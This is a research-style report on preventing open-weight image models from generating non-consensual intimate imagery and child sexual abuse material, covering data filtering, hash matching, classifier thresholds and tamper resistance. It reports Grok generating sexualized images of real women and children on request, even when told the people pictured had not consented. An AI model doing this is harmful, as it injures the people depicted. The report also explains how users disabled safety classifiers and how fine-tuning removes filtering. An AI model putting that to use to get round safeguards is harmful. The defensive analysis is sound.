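# Building restrictions against specific harms into open-weight AI models, with non-consensual intimate imagery as the main case

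## Open image models and the making of sexual images without consent

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Capable open-weight image generators have been public since 2022. Illustrators and researchers use them, as do people who want to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or quickly change the model. It can do neither once it has published the weights, so any lasting restriction has to be built into the weights themselves. Developers can try to do this before training, by leaving material out of the data, or afterwards, by suppressing what the model has learned and making the suppression hard to undo.

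Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of anyone under 18, including AI-generated imagery where the law covers it. A faked nude of a schoolgirl is both NCII and CSAM. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) point out that the distinction still matters to engineers because consent is never in question with CSAM and developers can check files against databases of known abuse images, whereas a nude image of an adult does not show whether that person consented to it.

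### Who is harmed, and how often

The victims are mostly women and girls. Ding and Suresh list mental and physical harm, damaged reputations, financial costs, broken relationships and withdrawal from online life. A watermark or a "fake" label does not undo the harm; in a study of public attitudes that they cite, people thought pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional. Children also face blackmail. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child exploitation in the United States, describes offenders who fake a nude of a child who has refused to send a real one. The centre identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

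Estimates of how many people this happens to depend heavily on what is counted. The broadest estimate comes from nationally representative surveys of children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in those countries had images of themselves turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, and that in some of those countries the rate was one child in 25. The surveys miss deepfakes that children don't know about or are unwilling to disclose.

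The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to view and assess abuse imagery, counts files instead. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024 according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The 2025 total included 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. Of these, 65% fell into the most extreme category in UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Subtracting videos from each year's total suggests that still images fell in 2025, if both totals count the same things. They have since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 against 4,512 in all of 2025, with girls in 98% of those for which analysts recorded age and sex.

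These figures count only the material that analysts found. They don't show how many children were affected, because the same child may appear many times, as the foundation warns in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. AI material remains a small part of the foundation's work, appearing in fewer than two in a thousand confirmed reports in 2025. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing it that year, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds.

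Under-18s in Britain can ask a helpline, Report Remove, to get sexual images of themselves taken down, and can say whether they think an image is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in the whole of 2025. Some of these images will have been made by ordinary photo editing, without AI.

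NCMEC's reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but most of the increase does not reflect growth in synthetic imagery. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC explains elsewhere that these concerned suspected CSAM in AI training datasets. According to a post at Stanford CIS, a Stanford centre for internet law, Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the remaining reports.

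| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other reporters found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
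| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 |

So only about 180,000 of the 1.5 million reports describe a person making, altering, possessing or trying to make such images. Companies' own labels do little to refine this number. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files flagged just over 11,000.

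The figures for adults tend to measure supply and traffic. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by the research firm Graphika in which 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Visitor counts don't measure the number of victims, because one visitor may make pictures of many people or of nobody.

### How an image generator works

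Most open image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in steps, guided by a prompt. Stable Diffusion, the best known, has three main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A denoising network uses those numbers to guide it as it removes noise from a compressed version of the picture. An image decoder then expands the result into pixels.

The denoising network learns by repairing damage. During training, software takes a compressed picture $x_0$ with its caption $c$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

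$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so $x_t$ goes from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network takes $x_t$, $t$ and $c$ as input and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between this prediction and the true $\epsilon$. After training on enough examples, the network can run the process in reverse. It starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, while the caption steers the result towards a picture that matches it.

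A network trained this way can draw a scene it has never seen, such as an astronaut riding a horse, by combining things it learned separately. This ability is called composition. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that a model with concepts of "child" and "sexual activity" can also combine those unless effective safeguards prevent it. Removing every abuse image from the training data is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

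Generating an image from text and editing a photograph pose different problems. When a model works from text alone, everything in the picture comes from the prompt and the weights, so a recognisable face appears only if the model has learned that person's face, as it may have for celebrities. When a user supplies a photograph, the model redraws some or all of it. The person's identity comes from the photograph, so the model only has to generate the body, and blocking the names of famous people does not prevent this. Screening prompts for forbidden words also fails where a tool takes no prompt, and Ding and Suresh note that many undressing tools require only the photo.

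### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model offline on their own hardware, with no account and no log. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of the original training because the model can already generate images.

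Training an adapter takes even less computation. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 16,000 for a correction of rank 8. The result is a small file that one person can train and thousands can load on top of the same base model. Most adapters have harmless uses, such as reproducing a drawing style, but on one dark-web forum in December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts found 202 custom models for abuse imagery, some of them trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Because such files are small and work offline, removing one from a website does little to stop people from sharing and using existing copies.

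### The releases of 2022

Faked sexual images predate open image models. Skilled users of photo-editing software could already make them, and from 2017 face-swapping and "nudifying" programs spread online. Kamachee and colleagues argue that until 2022 these methods took skill or time, or gave results that looked fake.

In April 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 became the first system to consistently produce roughly photorealistic pictures from a simple text prompt. OpenAI kept the weights private and let people use the model through an interface. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked the finished images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content past these controls, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate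 imagery of particular people.

Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 with open weights, a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked sexual output. On paper, it shared some of DALL-E 2's protections. But Stability AI trained it on LAION-5B, a weakly curated collection of web images that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some CSAM. The company filtered the data for the next version, Stable Diffusion 2. It also did not publicly report any testing of Stable Diffusion 1 for sexual capabilities or NCII.

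The classifier failed because users could easily switch it off, however accurate it was. It was a separate program that inspected each picture after the model had generated it. When a model runs on a company's server, the company can withhold any picture that fails such a check. On their own computers, users already had the picture when the check ran and controlled which programs ran, so they could disable the classifier without making the model any less capable. The licence had much the same weakness, since Stability AI had no way to see what people did with their copies.

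The early victims were mostly celebrities, whose faces the model could already draw. Within weeks, new personalisation software let users train the model to reproduce a face from a few photographs, and editing methods let them turn ordinary pictures into sexual ones, so anyone with a social media account or a school yearbook photo became a possible target. Volunteers then built interfaces that required no technical knowledge.

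### From developer to undressing app

Kamachee and colleagues describe the result as a supply chain. A small number of developers train base models and publish the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI distribute them. Modifiers download a model, fine-tune it or train an adapter for it, and upload the result, which others modify in turn. App makers build the specialised versions into websites or phone apps where a customer uploads a photo and gets back a nude version. People with some technical skill can skip the last stages and make the images at home.

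The case for restricting base models rests largely on the fact that a few of them underlie a much larger number of modified models. Kamachee and colleagues, who see the pattern of 2022 repeating itself in video, examined ten popular open-weight video model families through searches of Reddit, CivitAI and an archive of CivitAI's content. One family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos that their CivitAI searches returned. It also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so its general popularity explains most of that dominance. The skew was clearer among the modified models on CivitAI and the archive, where the same family had 62% of the sexual hits and 41% of the rest. Search hits are a rough measure, and the study uses sexual use in general as a stand-in for non-consensual use. Still, if so much use depends on so few base models, a handful of companies can affect much of it through their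 choices.

Existing tools are a reason to expect less from restrictions in new general-purpose models. Ding and Suresh count about 200 undressing programs and more than 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order. The ecosystem they describe relies on independently developed face-swapping and undressing models dating back to 2017, often built specifically to make sexual images without consent. These older tools will stay in circulation whatever developers do now, but their output often looks fake and they do one narrow job. Restricting new base models is still worthwhile because it can keep realistic and flexible tools from becoming easier to get.

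### Grok

A model kept on company servers can still be abused if the company sets few limits. Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking the account to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

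They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated a total of about three million sexualized images of men, women or children. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, and it classified images by what they showed, so the total is not strictly a count of NCII. The centre's much-quoted figure of 23,000 images of children is extrapolated from 101 in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all of them CSAM, which goes further than the centre's criteria can support. Even if heavily discounted, both overall estimates far exceed the 43,000 videos that one of the largest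 deepfake forums hosted at its peak in 2023.

Grok's controls were limited. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle. On 8 January, X limited image creation through the account to paying users, and output immediately dropped sharply. Stability AI had no way to impose such a limit on the copies of Stable Diffusion 1 on other people's computers. The following week, X barred requests for real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

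International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when the user said the people pictured had not consented. The British regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October.

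## Deciding what to restrict and against whom

Consent separates NCII from a lawful nude, but an image does not show whether the person in it consented. She may have commissioned it, or a former partner may have made the same image with an undressing app. The request for an image seldom settles the question either. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 1,526 conversations in which people on X asked Grok for intimate imagery and got it, and could sort them only by wording. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 the user wrote about somebody else. Most of those 1,469 were probably non-consensual, but some users may have had permission, and some who claimed to be the person pictured may have been lying.

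A developer choosing training data has less information, since a scraped image comes with a caption at best. The developer therefore has to restrict a visible proxy for lack of consent. Any proxy will restrict some lawful pictures and miss some abusive ones.

### The possible targets

The table compares six targets, on the assumption that the restriction works and nobody alters the model afterwards.

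| Target | What it could prevent | What could still get through | Lawful uses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People altogether | Nearly all sexual images made from text | Little, until someone modifies the model | Most illustration, advertising and portraiture |
| Children | Abuse images of children made from text | All abuse of adults; children in photos the user supplies | Picture books, family scenes, paediatrics |
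| Nudity | Realistic nudes of adults and children | Sexual poses in underwear or swimwear | Life drawing, anatomy, breastfeeding guides |
| Sexual conduct | Explicit scenes | Plain nudes of real people | Consensual adult work, erotic art, some sex education |
| Likenesses of real people | Fakes of people the model already knows | Anyone whose photo the user supplies | Satire, news illustration |
| Edits that undress a person | Turning an ordinary photo into a nude | Nudes made from text with an added likeness | Some figure drawing and costume work |

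The broadest restriction, removing images of people from the training data, is effective against prompting but limits what the model can be used for. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, describe an earlier experiment in which developers did this and afterwards could not get the model to draw a person of any kind. Such a model might be suitable for designing kitchens, but as Creţu and colleagues point out, it would be far less general than any that companies now sell or publish.

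An image has to show an identifiable person to count as NCII, so a developer might restrict likenesses, but users can add them after release. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counts 34,440 model variants on CivitAI with a celebrity tag. The word "sex" appears 722 times in their descriptions, though some of the sexual references are meant to discourage such use. If a developer removes celebrities from a base model, users can still get their likenesses from variants that hobbyists have made, and the removal does not protect a classmate whose photograph a user uploads.

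Undressing edits are closest to the harm, and restricting them would burden lawful users least, but they are hard to isolate. Many "nudifying" tools also generate sexual acts or video from a still photo, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), so a ban on removing clothes alone would be too narrow. And a model that can draw a nude body and repaint part of a photograph can already make an undressing edit. Photo editing is too useful to give up, so the ability to draw nude bodies is the one to remove. An old undressing program called DeepNude gives some idea of the effect. It could not undress men in pictures because its makers had trained it on women, according to an analysis that Ding and Suresh cite.

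That leaves nudity and sexual conduct. Creţu and colleagues consider sexual conduct hard to define and therefore hard to filter. Nudity is easier to define, but it includes a Titian nude and a photograph of a mastectomy scar as well as pornography. It also excludes pictures like those Grok made of women in bikinis, and exploitative pictures of clothed children in sexualised poses.

### Why removing illegal images is not enough

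A model may be able to produce child sexual abuse images even if its training data contained none, because models can combine concepts they learned separately (composition). Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated this with harmless concepts. They trained diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. Given enough training examples, the models could draw blondes wearing glasses. Hair colour and glasses are probably easy to combine, so the result does not show how readily a model would combine childhood with nudity. The law generally prevents researchers from testing that directly, but the lack of tests is no reason to assume that models would do it poorly.

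Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, was trained on both ordinary images of minors and pornography. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) describes it as the base model most popular with offenders at that time. Thorn is an American non-profit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse.

In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, with several AI companies, set out what developers should do about composition. They advise developers of open models in particular to make "best efforts" not to train the same model on both depictions of children and adult sexual content, whether in images, video or audio. A model built to make people look younger should have no adult sexual content in its training data at all, since someone could otherwise use it to turn pornography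 of adults into abuse images. Thorn and its partners expect this separation to have a significant effect.

Under the advice, the developer can choose which of the two to leave out. Creţu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the American definition of CSAM, which combines a person under 18 with sexually explicit conduct. Removing either element also removes the illegal images. They studied removing children because that category is narrower and less ambiguous. Their definition of a child includes paintings, sculptures and partial views of a body, because a model could combine a shape learned from artwork with textures learned from photographs.

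For a developer worried about NCII as a whole, removing sexual content and nudity from the training data is more useful than removing images of children, because it helps protect both adults and children. A model that has learned adult sexual content but nothing about children can still undress a woman in a photograph. It offers only limited protection to a child in a photograph, because the user supplies the child's appearance. Removing images of children also affects related subjects. In tests by Creţu and colleagues, some filtered models had trouble drawing a playground or drew mothers as noticeably older.

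A more precise restriction would leave both subjects, children and nudity, in place and block only their combination. Kale and colleagues list this as an open problem. Blocking the combination is awkward because a doctor may have a good medical reason to want an image of an unclothed child.

Companies have made uneven progress. Eleven have signed Thorn's principles, which commit them to "addressing the risk" of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content, a looser commitment than one to keep the two apart. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected the companies' own accounts of their progress, which Thorn did not audit. Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios, said that it separates the two, detecting sexual content with about 95% accuracy but having more difficulty judging age. Mistral AI said that it removes all nudity from its image data, but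 it gave up little because it had no image generator of its own. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, concluded that more companies needed a plan for composition.

### The case for lawful adult content

Most sexual imagery of consenting or fictional adults wrongs nobody. An artist may want to draw lovers, a sex educator may need explicit illustrations that no stock library sells, and a performer may want to make pictures of herself without paying a photographer. Some of the 57 Grok users who claimed to be the person in the picture may have been telling the truth. Open weights are especially useful to these people because they can work on their own computers without giving intimate photographs to a company or depending on its rules about sex.

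Broad filters also tend to reflect somebody's idea of what is indecent. Thorn and its partners warn that what counts as pornographic depends heavily on context, and that ignoring context can worsen discrimination against already marginalised groups. For instance, a filter might treat two men kissing as sexual but a man and a woman kissing as romantic. Thorn and its partners also warn that cleaning the data too aggressively may make a model worse at tasks unrelated to abuse.

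These are serious losses, and an open-weight developer has no way to spare the people who suffer them. A company running its own service could at least try to verify a performer's identity, but a weights file works the same for her and for someone impersonating her. Lawful users could add sexual content back by fine-tuning, but so could anyone else. People also use lawful adult models for unlawful purposes. In 2024 Thorn found that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on explicit adult images were the most popular means of making AI-generated CSAM in dark-web communities. The base model's training data also included images of children, so this is weaker evidence against an adult model trained without them.

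Developers might compromise by keeping paintings and diagrams of nudes in the training data and removing realistic photographs, which would preserve much of the material for art history and anatomy teaching. This would offer limited protection, though, because a model can combine nudity learned from paintings with realism learned from other photographs. Creţu and colleagues count sculptures of children as children for the same reason.

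For a general-purpose model that can edit photographs, the balance still favours leaving out explicit content and most realistic nudity. Artists and performers lose a convenient tool but have others, while the person in an uploaded photograph has no say in how it is edited. The argument is weaker for a specialised model built for adult work, but its makers have a stronger duty to keep children out of the training data, and they should expect some people to use the model to make sexual images of adults without their consent.

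### Three kinds of user

How strong a restriction has to be depends on who is trying to get past it. Data filtering, which removes material before training, can restrain someone who only writes prompts. So can concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Each method has to make success rare enough that the person gives up. A teenager with an undressing app also doesn't modify the model, but a restriction won't stop them if the app's maker has already removed it.

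An illustrator who fine-tunes a model on watercolours could accidentally restore its ability to produce unwanted content, because further training changes the weights and may disturb whatever was suppressing that content. The illustrator could then publish a less restricted model without realising it. To prevent this, a restriction has to survive ordinary training on unrelated pictures. Filtering the original training data has an advantage here, because watercolours do not supply the knowledge that the developer left out.

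A person who modifies the model to cause harm is much harder to stop. They can train it on examples of exactly what the developer removed, and try again after each failure. Only a restriction that makes modification slow, expensive or unreliable will help. Tamper-resistant training aims to do this by preparing a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. Kale and colleagues find few such methods that deal with adapters, which offenders favour. Many methods also require the developer to train against examples of the forbidden material, and developers are generally not allowed to possess CSAM.

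Creţu and colleagues warn against assuming that offenders who seek abuse images of children are only as patient as an average user. These offenders already break the law and use sophisticated means to trade material. They may share the cost of computing, and they may consider waiting for days safer than obtaining images of real abuse. The British government's AI Security Institute also expects offenders to keep misusing models after release, especially open-weight models that they run themselves. It warns in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent this misuse.

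### Measuring the effort

Creţu and colleagues offer a way to express how much a restriction slows someone down. The total time needed to get a wanted image is

$$T = t_1 + t_2 \times Q$$

where $t_1$ is the time it takes to modify the model, $t_2$ is the time it takes to generate and check one image, and $Q$ is the number of tries. For someone who only writes prompts, $t_1$ is zero. To find $Q$, let $r$ be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1-r)^n$, so $Q$ is the smallest $n$ for which

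$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen probability of at least one success. What counts as success depends on the user. Someone who wants a recognisable picture of a particular classmate will have a lower $r$ than someone who would accept any nude.

In a hypothetical case where one try in 20 succeeds ($r = 0.05$), a user needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a restriction reduces the success rate to one in 200 ($r = 0.005$), the user needs 598. At five seconds a try, the time rises from about 5 minutes to about 50. The developer could truthfully report a tenfold fall in the violation rate, the share of test prompts for which the model produces prohibited content. A teenager acting on impulse might well give up, but a determined person could leave the computer running for 50 minutes.

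The calculation treats every try as independent, so it overstates the restriction's strength if the user learns from failures and writes better prompts. Using more computers also shortens the wait. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might aim to delay a user for as long as 20 years. On one computer, at five seconds a try, that would require a success rate of about one in 42 million, which is far too low for a test with a few thousand prompts to detect.

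For an open-weight model, even a very low success rate may not matter, because the user can modify the model. Suppose the developer reduces $r$ by another factor of ten, to 0.0005. Prompting now takes 5,990 tries, or more than eight hours. But if the user can bring $r$ back to 0.05 by spending one hour modifying the model, the total drops to about an hour and five minutes. These numbers are also invented, but the hour is realistic. According to Creţu and colleagues, existing ways of adapting an image model take less than an hour on cheaply rented hardware. In their experiments, fine-tuning removed most of the protection from filtering. They conclude that a company that keeps its weights private should try to make $Q$ very large, while one that releases them needs to increase $t_1$, ideally until modifying the model takes as much effort as training one from scratch.

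The formula leaves out money, skill and the fear of being caught, all of which may deter people before time does. It also describes one person working alone. If a modification takes 1,000 hours and the modifier shares the result with 1,000 others, the work averages about an hour per person, and everyone except the modifier spends only the time needed to download the result. When setting $t_1$, a developer therefore has to account for the most capable person willing to share a modification.

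## Filtering the training data

Data filtering determines what a model learns in the first place. Image generators learn from hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned pictures, far more than people could look through, so developers automate the filtering. They match every file against lists of known abuse images, score the remaining pictures with image classifiers, search the captions for words that suggest a picture should be removed, and set a score above which pictures are removed. People then check samples of what the filter kept and removed, and the developer keeps a record of the removals.

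### Matching known images

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file and that identifies the file. Child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation compute hashes of images that their analysts have found to be criminal, and share the lists. A developer can then hash its own files and delete any that match, without anyone opening an illegal picture.

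An exact, or cryptographic, hash matches only identical files. Changing a single pixel gives an image a new hash, according to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. Perceptual hashing, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, tolerates small changes because pictures that look alike get similar hashes. But it doesn't identify what a picture depicts. Two very similar images of different objects could match, while two very different images of the same object would not, according to Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*.

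Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, so it misses new photographs of abuse. The lists also keep growing. The IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 that analysts added that year. Those additions make up about a tenth of the list, and a developer who last checked a dataset at the end of 2024 would miss any images that match them.

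Hash matching is also spreading to intimate images of adults. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain online services use it to detect intimate images shared without consent. A model developer could also check training data against a list of hashes, but this would catch only the small part of NCII that somebody has identified and listed.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset consists of 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with captions and automatic safety scores. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material before the release.

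In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that many hundreds of known abuse images had got through the filtering. Its author, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found known images with PhotoDNA and exact hashes, then looked for new ones with classifiers and a search for similar pictures. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) adds that the researchers examined some 32 million entries, concentrating on pictures that LAION's own classifier had tagged as unsafe, and considered their count "a significant undercount".

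A few thousand images among billions may have made little difference to what models could draw. The study, as quoted by 404 Media, suggests that the images probably had some influence beyond what a model could already do by combining children with sexual activity. It singles out repeated copies because they reinforce the likeness of particular victims. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* supports the concern about copies, reporting that earlier versions of the model sometimes reproduced training pictures, nearly all of which had many near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI removed the near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and then found no copying in a test of 50,000 prompts. Removing duplicates is therefore worth doing alongside the other filtering, in case an abuse image gets past it.

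LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links after comparing its files with hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with a list from Thiel. The Canadian centre's 14 million hashes matched 1,129 links, and the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million matched 18. Thiel's list had only 3,114 entries but matched the most links, 1,714, presumably because it came from a search of LAION-5B itself. Some links matched more than one list.

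LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, but the figure covers only material that the two organisations knew about by July 2024. LAION also relied on exact hashes, so a resized copy of a known image could have gone undetected. LAION acknowledges that current filters alone cannot guarantee protection, and urges anyone building a dataset from the web to obtain hash lists as well.

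Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the new version of the dataset but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models". Around the same time, Runway ML took down an early version of Stable Diffusion that was still easy to download.

### Scoring the rest

Developers need a classifier to find pictures that are not on any list. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples that gives each picture a score, usually between 0 and 1. A high score means the picture probably belongs to the category the developer wants to remove.

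OpenAI built filters to remove sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data. For each category, the company wrote a specification, collected a few hundred examples of what did and did not belong, and trained a first classifier. It then improved the classifier by retraining it on successive rounds of new labels. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged at a very sensitive setting, most of which were harmless. To reduce misses, OpenAI took known examples that the classifier tended to get wrong, searched the unlabelled data for similar pictures and had people label those too.

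A classifier may still overlook nudity that fills only a small part of a picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes this problem in a classifier that checks generated images and initially caught only one of 64 difficult pictures. OpenAI cleaned up the classifier's training labels, added harmless pictures with a sexual image pasted into one area, and had the classifier examine three overlapping parts of each picture. It then caught 50 of the 64. A classifier used to filter training data would have the same difficulty with nudity in the corner of a picture.

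Captions can help when the picture is unclear, but most come from text that websites attach to their images, which is often vague, wrong or unrelated to the picture.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold is the score above which the developer removes a picture. Lowering it catches more of the unwanted pictures and also throws out more harmless ones. Suppose a dataset has $N$ pictures, of which a share $p$ are nude. If the filter detects a share $d$ of the nude pictures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

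$$\text{nude pictures left in} = N\,p\,(1-d), \qquad \text{harmless pictures lost} = N\,(1-p)\,f$$

A hypothetical dataset contains a billion pictures, 3% of them nudes. A filter that detects 94% of the nudes and wrongly flags 5% of the other pictures would remove 28.2 million of the 30 million nudes and leave 1.8 million. It would also discard 48.5 million harmless pictures. The filter classifies about 95% of the pictures correctly, yet more than 60% of those it discards are harmless, because harmless pictures outnumber nudes by about 32 to 1.

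The next table adds two invented settings of the same filter.

| Threshold | Nudes detected | Harmless pictures flagged | Nudes left in | Harmless pictures lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 300,000 | 194 million |
| Middle | 94% | 5% | 1.8 million | 48.5 million |
| High | 80% | 1% | 6 million | 9.7 million |

Only a better classifier, not a different threshold, can bring both missed violations and wrongly discarded images close to zero. OpenAI set its thresholds for DALL-E 2 low because it is much harder to make a model forget something than to teach it something later. It removed about 5% of its data, and most of the discarded images broke none of its rules. The case for low thresholds is even stronger for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot correct it after release.

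Stable Diffusion 2's developers used two very different thresholds when they filtered its training data with LAION's classifier, which gives each image a score called "p_unsafe". According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, they trained version 2.0 with a threshold of 0.1, which excludes images that the classifier rated even slightly likely to be unsafe. They then made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further on the same dataset with a threshold of 0.98, which excludes only images rated almost certainly unsafe.

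One version of LAION's cleaned dataset leaves out everything that scored above 0.45. LAION chose that threshold by looking at samples and judging that it removed most sexual material. This took out 176 million links, or 3% of the total. By this standard, the final stage of training for Stable Diffusion 2.1 let in a good deal of sexual material, because it included images that scored between 0.45 and 0.98.

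The other version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out pictures only if their unsafe score is above 0.95 and their caption contains suspicious keywords. This filter removed 65 million links. LAION picked 0.95 because nearly all the abuse images it had matched scored higher. That is weaker support than it seems, because Thiel's team had searched mainly among pictures that LAION's classifier already rated as unsafe, which made high scores likely.

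### How well detectors find children

To filter out pictures of children, a developer needs a detector that can judge age. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on two hand-labelled samples of captioned web pictures. One had 10,000 pictures of people from the CC3M dataset, and the other had 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures in which software has detected a face. The methods included programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, keyword lists, and a language model that read the captions. The table gives the method with the highest detection rate for each type of evidence.

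| Test set | Evidence used | Pictures of children detected | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The combined methods flag a picture if either the image detector or the caption detector does, so they catch more children but also produce both detectors' false alarms. On CC3M, adding captions caught another 6 in every 100 pictures of children and wrongly flagged another 24 in every 100 pictures without children. Many of these false alarms came from a crude keyword search that looked for 556 terms anywhere in the caption, even inside other words, so that a search for "brat" also matches "celebration".

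Labelling is also slow. The best combination for CC3M took 0.17 seconds per picture, and the best for LAION-Face took 7.5 seconds. At those rates, labelling two billion pictures one after another would take between 10 and 476 years. Using more processors shortens the time, and Creţu and colleagues labelled 34 million LAION-Face pictures in nine days on eight powerful graphics processors. But they used a less accurate method, because the best one relied on commercial services that would have cost $23,400 and been far too slow. They estimate that this method found 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000 such pictures in the data.

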